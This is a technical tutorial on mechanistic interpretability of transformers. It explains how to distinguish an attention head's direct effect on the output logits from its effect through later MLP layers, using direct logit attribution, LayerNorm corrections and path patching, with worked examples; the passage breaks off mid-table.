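# Do attention heads act on a transformer's output directly or through its MLP layers? How to tell the two pathways apart

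## The routes from an attention head to the output logits

A transformer language model gives a score to every possible next token in a text. It computes these scores mainly with two kinds of component, attention heads and MLP layers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study what computation a trained network performs, often want to know what a particular head contributes. A head can raise the correct token's score in two main ways. The matrix at the end of the model can convert the head's output directly into a higher score, or the output can change what later MLP layers compute so that they raise the score. One head may do both on the same input. Telling the two apart takes care, partly because well-known papers use the word "direct" to mean different things.

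### The parts of the model

A transformer first turns each token, which is a word or piece of a word, into a vector called its embedding. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the rest of the model in a way that most later work follows. Each token position has a running vector, the residual stream. Every component reads from the stream and adds its output back in, so at any depth the stream equals the embedding plus the sum of all earlier outputs. A later component can remove an earlier contribution only by adding its negative.

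An attention head copies information from earlier positions, or from its own, into the stream at the current position. It multiplies the stream x_j at each source position j by a value matrix W_V, weights the results by attention scores A_ij, and multiplies the sum by an output matrix W_O:

a_i = W_O Σ_j A_ij W_V x_j

In textbook descriptions, an attention layer stacks the results of all its heads and multiplies them by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that this is the same as running each head separately and adding the outputs, so it makes sense to speak of a single head's output.

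An MLP layer works on one position at a time. It consists of neurons, and each neuron takes the dot product of the stream with a vector it reads, passes the result through a nonlinear function, and adds that multiple of a second vector, the one it writes, to the stream. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, give the sum over neurons u as

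MLP(x) = Σ_u g(x · w_in,u) w_out,u

where g is the nonlinearity. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

LayerNorm rescales the stream before each component reads it and once more at the end. It subtracts the mean, divides by the standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. Some models, such as Llama 2, use a variant called RMSNorm that does not subtract the mean. Apart from the division, these steps form a fixed map that an analyst can merge into the neighbouring weights. The divisor is a single number that varies with the input.

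Finally, the unembedding matrix W_U turns the last state of the residual stream into logits, one unnormalised score per possible next token. Many experiments track a logit difference, the correct token's logit minus that of a chosen wrong token. For example, *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) tested GPT-2 small on unfinished sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the next word should be "Mary". Over 100,000 such sentences, the correct name's logit was on average 3.56 higher than the wrong name's.

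### Splitting the logits

Take one head and call its output a. Wendler (2024), in *Direct logit attribution*, writes the logits, leaving out LayerNorm, as

logits = W_U(a + R(a)) = W_U a + W_U R(a)

where R stands for the computation after the head: the MLP of the same layer and all later layers. Wendler labels the first term the direct effect and the second the indirect effect. The labels are convenient but slightly loose. The token embedding and the outputs of other heads also have to go somewhere in this formula, and R(a) is the only place for them, so the second term does not vanish when the head does nothing. It is safer to compare two runs. If an experimenter replaces a with some other value a′, the logits change by

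W_U(a′ − a) + W_U(R(a′) − R(a))

The first term depends only on the head's output and the unembedding. The second depends on everything downstream, and it bundles several routes together.

One indirect route runs through later MLP layers. The head's output changes the input to some neurons, which changes their output. Another route runs through later heads. The earlier head can alter any of a later head's queries, keys and values. Queries and keys determine where the later head attends, and values determine what information it carries. Routes can also be mixed, for example from the head to an MLP layer, then to a later head, and then to the logits.

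Suppose, with invented numbers, that a one-layer model has a single MLP neuron that outputs its input when positive and zero otherwise, and that each unit of its output adds 1.5 to the correct logit. An attention head adds 0.5 to that logit directly and 3 to the neuron's input. If the rest of the residual stream contributes −1 to the neuron's input, the head raises that input from −1 to 2. The neuron then adds 3 to the logit, so the head's total effect is 3.5. If the rest of the stream contributes −4 instead, the neuron outputs zero with or without the head, and only the direct effect of 0.5 remains. The head's output vector is the same in both cases, and its direct effect can be calculated from that vector and the unembedding, but its effect through the MLP also depends on what other components add to the stream.

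### Which routes exist in which model

A transformer's architecture determines which routes connect a head to the logits, so some routes can be ruled out without any measurement. Elhage and colleagues worked mostly with attention-only transformers, which have no MLP layers and so no MLP route. In a one-layer model of this kind, heads affect the logits only directly, while in a two-layer model, a first-layer head can also act through second-layer heads.

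In a one-layer model with an MLP after its attention layer, a head can affect the logits by exactly two routes, directly and through the MLP. This is the simplest setting for comparing them, because almost everything is linear once the attention scores are fixed. The input to each neuron is a sum of one term from the token embedding and one from each head. Each neuron's activation also affects the logits linearly (through W_U times the vector the neuron writes), apart from the final LayerNorm. The activation function is therefore the only major nonlinearity on the MLP route.

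This holds only if the MLP comes second. Some models compute attention and MLP side by side from the same input, mainly to speed up training. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022) gives the layer as

x + Attn(LN₁(x)) + FF(LN₂(x))

where FF is the MLP and LN₁ and LN₂ are two LayerNorms. The MLP here reads x, which does not yet contain the output of the heads beside it. A head in such a model cannot feed the MLP of its own layer, and Wendler's R has to lose that MLP. The Pythia models, a family with 70 million to 12 billion parameters that *Pythia* (2023) introduced for research of this kind, use the same parallel arrangement. In the last layer of a Pythia model a head has only the direct route, even though there is an MLP right next to it.

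The number of routes grows exponentially with the number of layers after the head. If the layers are numbered 1 to L and each layer's attention and MLP count as separate steps, a head in layer l of a sequential model has 2(L − l) + 1 steps after it. A route can pass through or skip each step, so there are 2^(2(L − l) + 1) routes. In a parallel model, a route has three options at each later layer (its attention, its MLP or neither), so there are 3^(L − l) routes.

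| Model, and where the head sits | Through MLP layers? | Through later heads? | Routes, including the direct one |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, attention only | no | no | 1 |
| Two layers, attention only; first layer | no | yes | 2 |
| One layer with MLP, sequential | yes | no | 2 |
| One layer with MLP, parallel | no | no | 1 |
| Twelve layers, sequential; last layer | yes | no | 2 |
| Twelve layers, sequential; first layer | yes | yes | 8,388,608 |
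| Twelve layers, parallel; first layer | yes | yes | 177,147 |

GPT-2 small is a twelve-layer sequential model. Of the 8.4 million routes from one of its first-layer heads to the output logits, 4,095 pass through MLP layers alone and 2,047 through later attention layers alone. Nearly all the rest pass through both. Splitting each attention layer into its individual heads makes the numbers far larger. Elhage and colleagues note that the number of two-head chains grows with the square of the number of layers, and the number of three-head chains with the cube. Most of these routes presumably contribute almost nothing to the logits, but there are too many to list one by one, so practical methods work with groups of routes.

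The counts also assume that the head writes at the final position, whose next token the model is predicting. The unembedding computes that prediction from the residual stream at that position alone, and MLP layers don't move information between positions. So what a head writes at an earlier position has no direct or MLP-only route to the prediction, because a later head must first move it to the final position.

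Induction heads show how one attention head can affect the logits through another. They find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever followed it. In the two-layer models of Elhage and colleagues, they depend on a first-layer head that records, at each position, which token came just before. The useful output of that first-layer head sits at an earlier position and matters only because it changes the keys that help determine where the induction head attends. Scoring the first-layer head by its direct contribution to the final logits would miss this effect.

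### Total, direct and indirect effects

This vocabulary comes from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that measures how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) credits Robins and Greenland with defining the "pure direct effect" in 1992. Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013, first published in 2001) renamed it the natural direct effect and extended the idea to the effect along any chosen set of paths.

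Pearl's example is a drug that causes headaches, so patients take aspirin, which also affects the disease. The total effect compares patients with and without the drug. To measure the natural direct effect, one gives the drug but holds each patient's aspirin at what that patient would have taken without the drug. To measure the natural indirect effect, one withholds the drug but gives each patient the aspirin they would have taken with it. This is awkward in medicine because nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated. With a neural network, an experimenter can run the same input again under any intervention, as Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) observed when they brought the method to language models in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*.

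Vig and colleagues changed the input text, for example from "The nurse said that" to "The man said that", which raised the ratio of the probability of "he" to that of "she" from about 0.14 to 13.1. They treated a head or neuron as the intermediate variable, so their indirect effect is the part of the change that passes through that head or neuron. A head that writes directly to the logits can therefore have a large indirect effect.

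Later work on individual components mostly intervenes on the component itself. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, did so for whole attention and MLP layers, and the definitions carry over to a single head:

- The total effect is the change in the output when an experimenter replaces the head's output (with its value from another input, an average or zero) and recomputes everything after it.
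- The direct effect is the part of that change that reaches the unembedding without passing through any later head or MLP layer. Direct logit attribution, which multiplies the head's output by the unembedding, estimates it.
- The indirect effect is the part that passes through at least one later component of any kind.
- The MLP-mediated effect is the part of the indirect effect that passes through later MLP layers while later heads keep their original outputs.

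In general, direct and indirect effects need not sum to the total effect. Pearl proved that the total effect equals the direct effect minus the indirect effect of the reverse change, which reduces to a plain sum in linear systems. A transformer is not linear, but its direct and indirect routes meet only in the final addition, so the two effects do sum to the total if the last LayerNorm's scale is held fixed. The effects of the individual routes within the indirect effect need not sum to it. For example, a neuron may activate only when it receives input from both the head and a later head that responds to it, in which case neither route alone accounts for the result.

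A head's indirect effect can pass through later attention heads as well as MLP layers. In the circuit that Wang and colleagues traced for the Mary-and-John sentences, some heads write a signal at the final position that changes the queries of later heads. This keeps the later heads from attending to the repeated name, and they copy the other name instead. An analyst who subtracted the direct effect from the total and assigned the remainder to MLP layers would wrongly attribute this head-to-head influence to them.

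In the same paper, Wang and colleagues call an effect direct if it avoids other attention heads, and they let the MLP layers in between recompute. Their path patching, which changes what a head sends along chosen routes only, therefore counts the MLP route as direct. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) does the same. In the terms above, both papers measure the direct and MLP-mediated effects together. This could matter even for a task that looks like pure copying, because GPT-2 small could still do the task when the experimenters knocked out any single MLP layer after the first, but failed when they knocked out all of them. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) uses "direct" in the narrow sense, for effects that pass through only the normalisation and the unembedding between a component and the logit.

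### Why the route matters

A head that writes the answer can be explained fairly briefly. If the tokens it attends to match the tokens whose logits rise when its output is multiplied by the unembedding, the head copies. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) points out that such explanations fit a head that copies a token already in the text, but do not help when the model has to predict a word that has not appeared there. A head that supplies an input to a later computation may write a vector that has no clear meaning when multiplied by the unembedding. Explaining that head requires finding the neurons that take the vector as input and working out what they do with it.

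*Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) studies small transformers that predict the rank of an elliptic curve, a number-theoretic property, from data listed by prime number. Across 50 models, the MLP in the second layer dominated the logits, with a mean contribution 7.5 times that of an individual head, and all heads together accounted for less than 15% of the variance in the logits. When the researchers patched the residual stream of a representative model, they found that the positions of particular primes determined the prediction at the first layer, and the position of a single special summary token determined it at the second. Only attention can move information between positions, so the heads must have gathered the evidence that the MLP used.

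## Measuring a head's direct effect on the correct logit

The direct route is easier to measure than the MLP route because only the final LayerNorm and the unembedding stand between the head's output and the logits. Measurements of both routes still depend on which inputs the experimenter compares, which score they track and what they replace the head's output with.

### Choosing the prompts

Most experiments use a pair of prompts that differ in one relevant detail and have the same number of tokens. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) gives the example of "The Eiffel Tower is in" (the clean prompt) and "The Colosseum is in" (the corrupted prompt). In activation patching, the experimenter runs the model on the clean prompt and saves its internal values. They then run it on the corrupted prompt twice, once normally and once while overwriting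 a single component's output with the saved value. If the answer moves from "Rome" back towards "Paris", that component carries information that distinguishes the two prompts.

Patching between two prompts can only reveal components that respond to the difference between them. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate this by pairing the Colosseum prompt with several others. Comparing it with an Italian translation locates the parts of the model that track the language, comparing it with "The Louvre is in" locates those that handle the landmark, and comparing "in the city of" with "in the country of" locates those that select which fact to recall. A head that raises the score of every place name would behave the same way in the Colosseum and Louvre runs, so patching between them would miss it.

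The choice of corruption matters even within one task. Zhang and Nanda patched every head of GPT-2 small on the Mary-and-John sentences and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. When they corrupted the second "John", they detected at most one of the three main name-mover heads, which copy the answer to the output. When they corrupted the two names in the first clause instead, almost every version of the method detected all three. They attribute the difference to the two corruptions tracing different information through the model, so they recommend trying several.

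Some researchers corrupt a prompt by adding random noise to the embeddings of its key tokens, so they don't have to find a matching prompt. Zhang and Nanda advise swapping tokens instead where possible, because noise can break the mechanism under study. On clean prompts, the name-mover heads gave 58% of their attention to the correct name. With noise on the repeated name, they gave 26% to the correct name and 21% to the wrong one. In a test of factual recall in GPT-2 XL, the peak effect of the middle MLP layers was also two to five times as high with noise as with swapped tokens. Effects measured with noise for one route are therefore not comparable to effects measured with swaps for the other.

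The direction of the patch matters too, especially for a head that acts through a neuron. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A first-layer head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a second-layer neuron that receives both words raises the logit of "Prize". Putting the head's corrupted output into the clean run breaks the prediction, which shows that the head is necessary. Putting the head's clean output into a run on random words doesn't restore the prediction, because the neuron still lacks "Peace", but putting the neuron's clean output into that run does. Patching from clean to corrupted would therefore find the neuron but miss the head.

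### Choosing the score

The correct token's logit is the simplest score, and "direct effect on the correct logit" literally refers to it. But a head can raise this logit without making the correct answer more likely, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the model's predictions unchanged.

The logit difference cancels out anything that affects both tokens equally. In the Mary-and-John task, a head that boosts all names equally leaves it unchanged, while a head that favours "Mary" over "John" changes it. The difference can also rise because the wrong token's logit fell. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that this is a particular risk when patching into a corrupted run, where the model strongly favours the wrong answer. Any patch that damages the model in general will weaken that preference and look like an improvement. Recording the two logits separately shows which one changed. The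 difference also excludes every token outside the chosen pair, so the wrong token should be a plausible competitor.

Probability is easier to interpret but harder to divide among components. If only two tokens have any real probability, raising their logit difference from −1 to 1 takes the correct token from 27% to 73%, while raising it from 4 to 6 takes it from 98.2% to 99.8%. A head that adds 2 to the difference would get very different scores in the two cases, even though its output is the same.

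Probability can also hide heads that work against the answer. In Zhang and Nanda's corrupted runs, the original answer had an average probability of only 0.03, so no head could lower it by more than that. One head that Wang and colleagues had found to oppose the correct name lowered the probability by 0.022, just short of the detection threshold of 0.027, but the logit difference detected it. Probabilities cause a related problem for gradient methods, because the gradient through the final softmax, which turns logits into probabilities, vanishes when the model is very confident. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) attributes logits instead partly for this reason.

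Log-probability avoids some of this but levels off once the model is nearly certain. Accuracy changes only when a token crosses a threshold, so it tends to attribute the whole effect to the component that caused the crossing. The logit difference is usually the best main score for comparing routes, with the correct logit reported next to it. Many papers divide the patching effect by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs, so that 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery. Dividing the direct and MLP-mediated effects by the same gap keeps them comparable.

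### Choosing the replacement value

To measure what a head contributes, an experimenter has to choose an output to replace the head's own. Zero is the simplest choice, though it has no special meaning inside a transformer. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) repeats Nanda's argument about a head that adds the same large vector on every input. Later layers may have learned to rely on that constant, so zeroing the head could ruin the model's predictions even though the head carries no information about the input. *Marginals Before Conditionals* (2026), which zeroed every head in a four-layer model, notes that zeroing gives later layers inputs unlike any in training.

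Replacing a head's output with its average over a dataset keeps the constant part and removes only what varies across inputs. Replacing it with the head's output on the other prompt of a pair removes even less, because it keeps everything the two prompts have in common. This is useful for questions such as how the head helps the model choose "Mary" over "John".

A head's measured direct effect can depend heavily on what replaces its output. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a head contributes 2 units of logit difference on the clean prompt, 1.5 on average over the dataset, and −1 on the corrupted prompt. With the scale of the final LayerNorm held fixed, its direct effect is 2 when its output is replaced with zero, 0.5 when replaced with the dataset mean, and 3 when replaced with its output on the corrupted prompt. All three numbers are correct, but a paper that gives one of them without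 naming the replacement is hard to interpret. Comparing a direct effect measured against zero with an MLP-mediated effect measured against the mean would be meaningless.

Unfamiliar inputs are less of a worry when measuring the direct effect than the total effect, because only the final LayerNorm receives the replacement, not any later head or MLP layer.

### Deriving direct logit attribution

Direct logit attribution (DLA) estimates the direct effect from a single run. Let r be the final residual stream at the position where the model makes its prediction. It is the sum of the token embedding and the outputs of all heads and MLP layers. The final LayerNorm turns it into

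LN(r) = γ ⊙ (r − r̄) / σ(r) + β

where r̄ is the mean of the entries of r, σ(r) is their standard deviation, γ and β are learned vectors, and ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication.

To find one head's share of the correct token's logit, an analyst first multiplies the token's row of the unembedding by γ, entry by entry. Call the result u_y, where y is the correct token. The vector β contributes a constant that does not depend on the input, so it can go into a separate term b_y along with any bias in the unembedding. Subtracting the mean is linear, so the analyst can do it to each component's output c separately. The only obstacle left is σ(r), which depends on all the components together. DLA uses the value recorded in the actual run and treats it as a constant. The logit then splits into a plain sum:

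logit_y = b_y + Σ_c u_y · (c − c̄) / σ(r)

The term for a head with output a is its DLA score for the correct logit:

DLA_y(a) = u_y · (a − ā) / σ(r)

For the difference between the correct token y and a wrong token w, the analyst replaces u_y with u_y − u_w:

DLA_y−w(a) = (u_y − u_w) · (a − ā) / σ(r)

One run gives the scores of every head and MLP layer. These scores, the token embedding's score and the constant add up exactly to the logit, so the analyst can use the sum to check the code. To measure a head's effect relative to another prompt instead of zero, the analyst replaces a with a − a′, where a′ is the head's output on the other prompt, and keeps σ(r) from the original run.

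Papers differ in how much of LayerNorm they include. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) keeps both γ and the recorded standard deviation. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (Zeng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) leaves LayerNorm out. Omitting only the standard deviation does not change how heads rank on a single prediction, because every head's score is divided by the same value. It does affect averages over prompts, because prompts with a larger residual stream then count for more. Omitting γ can change the ranking even on a single prediction.

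A head's output is a sum over the positions it attends to, so DLA can also show which source tokens the head's contribution came from. Zeng and colleagues use this to find heads through which a user's instruction contributes more to the next token than a conflicting system instruction. They strengthen the system instruction's contribution in those heads and weaken the user's. On one benchmark, this raised how often models followed the system instruction from below 18% to as much as 92%.

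Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, use a similar score for questions whose answer does not appear word for word in the relevant passage. A head may attend to "Eiffel Tower" and write a vector that favours the name "Yuki", which a method based on attention alone would miss. They compared what each head writes towards the answer from the relevant passage with what it writes from the rest of the text. Disabling the 50 top-scoring heads in Qwen3-8B reduced a measure of overlap with the correct answer from 0.401 to zero, while disabling the 50 heads chosen by the best attention-based method reduced it to 0.292. Projecting onto the answer therefore helps to find heads that matter, at least as a group.

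DLA grew out of the logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. The logit lens shows how the prediction develops with depth by applying the final LayerNorm and unembedding to the whole residual stream at an intermediate layer, as if the model ended there. *InversionView* (2024) describes DLA as an extension of the same idea to single components. The change in logit lens values across a layer only approximates that layer's DLA score, because the logit lens uses a different LayerNorm scale at each depth.

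### Why LayerNorm makes the estimate inexact

Taking a head's output out of the residual stream changes σ(r), and DLA ignores that. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, give the exact direct effect of a component with output c as

DE(c) = LN(r)W_U − LN(r − c)W_U

This formula treats vectors as rows, so W_U comes second. The experimenter runs the whole model, subtracts c from the final residual stream, applies LayerNorm again and compares the logits. The subtraction doesn't change the output of any later head or MLP layer. To measure against a replacement value instead of zero, the experimenter subtracts the head's output and adds the replacement. *Successor Heads* (2023) used mean outputs as the replacements for heads that map a token to the next one in a sequence, such as "Monday" to "Tuesday".

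A two-dimensional example shows how direct logit attribution (DLA) can differ from a head's exact direct effect. Suppose normalisation divides a vector by its length, as RMSNorm does up to a constant. Let the final residual stream be r = (3, 4), which has length 5, and let the correct token's unembedding direction be u = (1, 1). The logit is (3 + 4)/5 = 1.4. If a head wrote c = (3, 0), DLA takes the dot product of c and u, which is 3, and divides it by the recorded length to get 3/5 = 0.6. Without the head, the stream is (0, 4), which has length 4, so the logit becomes 4/4 = 1. The exact direct effect is therefore 1.4 − 1 = 0.4.

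Removing the head shortened the stream, so the rest of it counted for more after normalisation. Writing s for the length with the head and s′ for the length without it, the relation is

DE(c) = u · c / s + u · (r − c) × (1/s − 1/s′)

The first term is the DLA score. The second is the score of everything else in the stream, multiplied by the change in scale. In the example it is 4 × (1/5 − 1/4) = −0.2. Other outputs in the same stream give quite different errors:

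| Head output c | DLA | Exact direct effect |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 0.6 | 0.40 |
| (0, 4) | 0.8 | 0.40 |
| (1, 2) | 0.6 | −0.01 |
| (2, −2) | 0 | 0.25 |

The first two outputs add up to the whole stream. Their DLA scores add up to the logit, 1.4, but their exact effects add up to only 0.8. The third output has the same DLA score as the first but almost no exact effect, because removing it also shortens the stream, which nearly offsets the lost score. The fourth writes nothing towards the token, but removing it makes the stream longer, which lowers the logit.

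*Influence Score and Transformers interpretability* (2026) argues, in a common defence of projection scores, that they remain suitable under LayerNorm because they compare components within the same residual state. The argument holds for ranking heads by what they write, but ranking them by the effect of removing each one can give a different order, as the first two rows of the table show.

### How large the error is in GPT-2 small

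Baroni and colleagues measured the gap between DLA and the exact direct effect on the correct next token's logit. They did this for every attention head of GPT-2 small on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens, and expressed the average absolute gap as a percentage of the average absolute size of the exact effect.

They repeated the measurement in a version of the model without LayerNorm. They made this version by replacing the standard deviation in one LayerNorm at a time with a fixed average and fine-tuning the model after each replacement. As a control, they fine-tuned another copy that kept its LayerNorms for the same number of steps.

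| Version of GPT-2 small | Mean error of DLA | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 49.07% | 29.92% to 66.10% |
| Fine-tuned with LayerNorm | 57.85% | 38.52% to 74.52% |
| Fine-tuned without LayerNorm | 0% | 0% to 0% |

The zero follows from the algebra, because a fixed divisor makes the two formulas identical. The control shows that the improvement did not come from the extra training. The first two intervals overlap substantially, so the result does not show that ordinary fine-tuning increased the error.

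An average error of about half the true effect is serious when reporting a single head's effect. But that figure is for raw logits, and most studies of specific tasks use logit differences. As the second term of the equation above shows, the error depends on the score of everything else in the residual stream. For a raw logit, that score can include a large amount common to all tokens, which cancels in a logit difference.

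Suppose, with invented numbers, that the rest of the stream contributes −27 to the correct logit and −30 to the wrong one. If removing a head increases the scaling factor by 1%, the correct logit shifts by −0.27 and the wrong one by −0.30, so the difference between them shifts by only 0.03. The error on each raw logit is about ten times the error on the difference because nearly all of it is the same for both tokens.

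The absolute error will often be smaller for a logit difference, but the percentage error may not be, because the head's contribution to the difference may also be small. Baroni and colleagues did not test logit differences, so their 49% is neither an estimate nor an upper limit for them. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that centring the logits so that they average zero helps with the part shared by all tokens. TransformerLens, a popular library for these experiments, does this by default. Computing the exact effect is safer and takes only one subtraction, one normalisation and one multiplication per head, without rerunning the model.

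### Whether to hold the scale fixed

DLA is a reasonable measure of what a head writes towards a token, but the exact direct effect is a better measure of what removing the head would do at the output. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) describes LayerNorm as creating a zero-sum relation between components. When one of them shrinks, LayerNorm amplifies the others, which partly makes up for the loss. The paper holds the scale constant to measure a component's contribution before this compensation, and DLA follows the same reasoning.

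Recomputing the final LayerNorm in some measurements and holding its scale fixed in others can produce a false indirect effect. The two-dimensional example has no later layers, so the head's total effect equals its exact direct effect of 0.4. An analyst who subtracted the DLA score of 0.6 from that total would get an indirect effect of −0.2 and might conclude that later MLP layers counteract the head. Treating the LayerNorm the same way in every measurement, either recomputing it or holding its scale fixed, avoids this error.

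Researchers who freeze LayerNorm sometimes fix the mean as well as the divisor. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested both versions in GPT-2 small while looking for backup heads, which contribute more when other heads are missing. Its score for recovering the known backup heads, where 1 is perfect, was 0.941 with normal LayerNorms, 0.983 with the divisors fixed, and 0.978 with the means fixed too. The divisor accounted for most of the difference in this test, which fits the algebra, because subtracting a mean is linear.

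Another option is to study models that have no normalisation. *Sparsity Moves Computation* (2026) trained small transformers this way and reports that the same patterns appeared with RMSNorm, though the differences were smaller. Removing LayerNorm from an existing model produces a slightly different model, so an exact score in the altered model is only indirect evidence about the original. In Baroni and colleagues' experiment, GPT-2 small's prediction loss on the text they used rose from 2.79 to 2.88.

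Baroni and colleagues also tested attribution patching, which uses gradients to approximate the result of patching each component. Removing LayerNorm did not improve its accuracy on 480 Mary-and-John prompts. Attribution patching estimates effects that pass through later layers, where attention and MLP neurons are also nonlinear. In direct logit attribution (DLA), the final LayerNorm is the only source of error relative to the exact direct effect.

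### What a direct score leaves open

The DLA formula does not include the weights of later MLP layers, so a large score does not show whether the MLP route adds to the direct effect, cancels it or is absent.

A large score does not even show that removing the head would matter. Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, studied cases in which language models write a wrong plus or minus sign while calculating determinants or integrals. They measured each head's DLA score for the wrong sign's logit minus the right one's, and then zeroed selected heads at that position. If a head's total effect matched its DLA score, zeroing it would change the logit difference by the same amount with the opposite sign. Two models broke this pattern in opposite ways:

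| Model and task | Head | DLA | Change when zeroed | Change in a second test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4, determinants | layer 36, head 33 | +2.89 | −0.46 | +0.01 |
| Phi-4, integrals | layer 36, head 33 | +3.99 | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Gemma-3-27B, integrals | layer 60, head 4 | −0.01 | +1.36 | +0.51 |
| Gemma-3-27B, integrals | layer 60, head 5 | about 0 | −1.01 | −0.45 |

The second test repeated the same cases for Phi-4 and used new cases for Gemma. The Phi-4 head had the highest DLA score of any head in the study, higher than any MLP layer in the same model, but zeroing it had almost no effect. Later components may have compensated for its absence, or a later component may have been erasing what the head wrote. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) found such erasure in a four-layer model. Zeroing the head does not show which of these happened.

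The Gemma heads had almost no direct score but a clear effect when zeroed. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the heads act through later MLP layers. This is plausible for heads so near the end of the model, but the experiment does not isolate that route. Zeroing a head also changes the input to any later attention layer and the scale of the final LayerNorm. The last row of the two-dimensional example shows that a change in scale alone can produce an effect when DLA is zero. To show that the MLP layers are responsible, the experiment would have to hold the other routes fixed.

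The sign of the direct score can also be misleading. *Shared relations, specific choices* (2026) measured each component's direct contribution with the final normalisation fixed, and compared it to a derivative-based measure of the component's net influence on the output. The two measures had opposite signs for one attention layer of a Llama 3.2 model.

An important head can have a low score if it mainly supplies input to a later component. In the imagined "Nobel Peace Prize" circuit, the first-layer head's direct effect on "Prize" could be zero. *InversionView* therefore recommends first finding which heads affect the logits directly, for example by path patching, then applying DLA only to those heads.

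Rankings by DLA also tend to favour late layers, where fewer components remain to transform what a head writes. Gema and colleagues checked their ranking against activation patching, and both methods placed the top heads mostly in the upper layers. But the two top-ten lists shared only two heads in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B. Gema and colleagues recommend treating the top heads as important collectively, without assuming that each one matters by itself.

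Sometimes a head with a low score does contribute little. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* found near-zero DLA scores for every first-layer head in a small model that continues numerical sequences. Replacing those heads' outputs with their means raised the model's squared error only from 0.0001 to 0.0002, so the heads' responses to particular inputs could not have mattered much by any route. The DLA scores alone could not have established this, because a first-layer head that fed a crucial neuron could also have scored near zero.

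## Measuring the part of the effect that passes through MLP layers

To measure the effect through MLP layers, the experimenter has to change what the head sends to the later MLP layers, keep the rest of the model as it was, and rerun those layers. This is a form of path patching, the method Wang and colleagues introduced to trace the Mary-and-John circuit.

### The procedure for one head

The steps below measure each route for one head on one pair of prompts. Freezing a component means holding its output at its value from step 1. Each effect is the drop in the logit difference relative to step 1, so a positive number means the head increased the logit difference in favor of the correct token through that route.

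1. **Original run.** Run the model on the original prompt. Record the head's output a, the outputs of all later heads and MLP layers, the scale of the final LayerNorm, and the logit difference.
2. **Counterfactual run.** Run the model on the other prompt and record the head's output a′. If the replacement is zero or a stored average, skip this step.
3. **Total effect.** Run the original prompt with a′ in place of a, and recompute everything after the head.
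4. **Direct effect.** Put a′ in place of a in the final residual stream, with all later heads and MLP layers frozen.
5. **MLP-mediated effect.** Send a′ to the later MLP layers and recompute them. Keep the later heads frozen, and leave a in the final residual stream.
6. **Effect through later heads.** Send a′ to the later heads and recompute them. Keep the later MLP layers frozen, and leave a in the final residual stream.

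In step 5, the experimenter works through the later MLP layers in order. Let x_k be the residual stream that MLP layer k reads in the original run, and let δ = a′ − a. The output of layer k then changes by

Δ_k = MLP_k(x_k + δ + Σ_{j<k} Δ_j) − MLP_k(x_k)

where MLP_k includes the layer's own LayerNorm, and the sum covers the MLP layers between the head and layer k. With the scale σ of the final LayerNorm fixed, the MLP-mediated effect is

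−(u_y − u_w) · Σ_k Δ_k / σ

after subtracting the mean of each Δ_k. The minus sign turns a change into a drop.

The inner sum accounts for the routes that pass through more than one MLP layer. Without it, the formula would cover only the routes with a single MLP layer. For a first-layer head of GPT-2 small, those are 12 of the 4,095 MLP-only routes. In a parallel model such as Pythia, the first MLP layer to include is in the layer after the head's.

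A shortcut for step 5 is to run the original prompt with a′ in place of a everywhere, freeze the later heads, and recompute the MLP layers. The resulting drop combines the direct and MLP-mediated effects, so subtracting the direct effect leaves the MLP-mediated one. The subtraction is exact if the final LayerNorm's scale is the same in both measurements.

Steps 5 and 6 exclude routes that pass through both an MLP layer and a later head. Step 5 therefore gives zero for a head that writes only at earlier positions, even if an MLP layer at those positions transforms its output.

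Path patching can also distinguish two structures that Heimersheim and Nanda call mediation and amplification. In mediation, a head affects the output only through some later component. In amplification, the head also affects the output directly, and the later component boosts or cancels that signal. Replacing the head's output everywhere changes the logits in both cases, but step 4 gives a nonzero effect only in amplification.

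### A toy model with one neuron

Consider a one-layer model without a final LayerNorm, in which

logit difference = h + 2·ReLU(h + e − 1)

Here h is the head's output, and e is what the rest of the residual stream adds to the neuron's input. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. The first h is the direct route, and the second is the route through the neuron.

Path patching treats the two appearances of h as separate variables. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) extends the method to any set of paths through a network by rewriting the network as a tree. Each step that uses a shared value gets its own copy of that value and of everything that produced it. An experimenter can then change the input to one path without affecting the others. The paper also shows that the result is a deterministic version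 of Pearl's path-specific effect.

Suppose that h is 2 in the original run and the experimenter replaces it with 0. The table gives the result for two values of e:

| Step | Direct h | Neuron's h | Logit difference, e = 1 | Drop | Logit difference, e = 0 | Drop |
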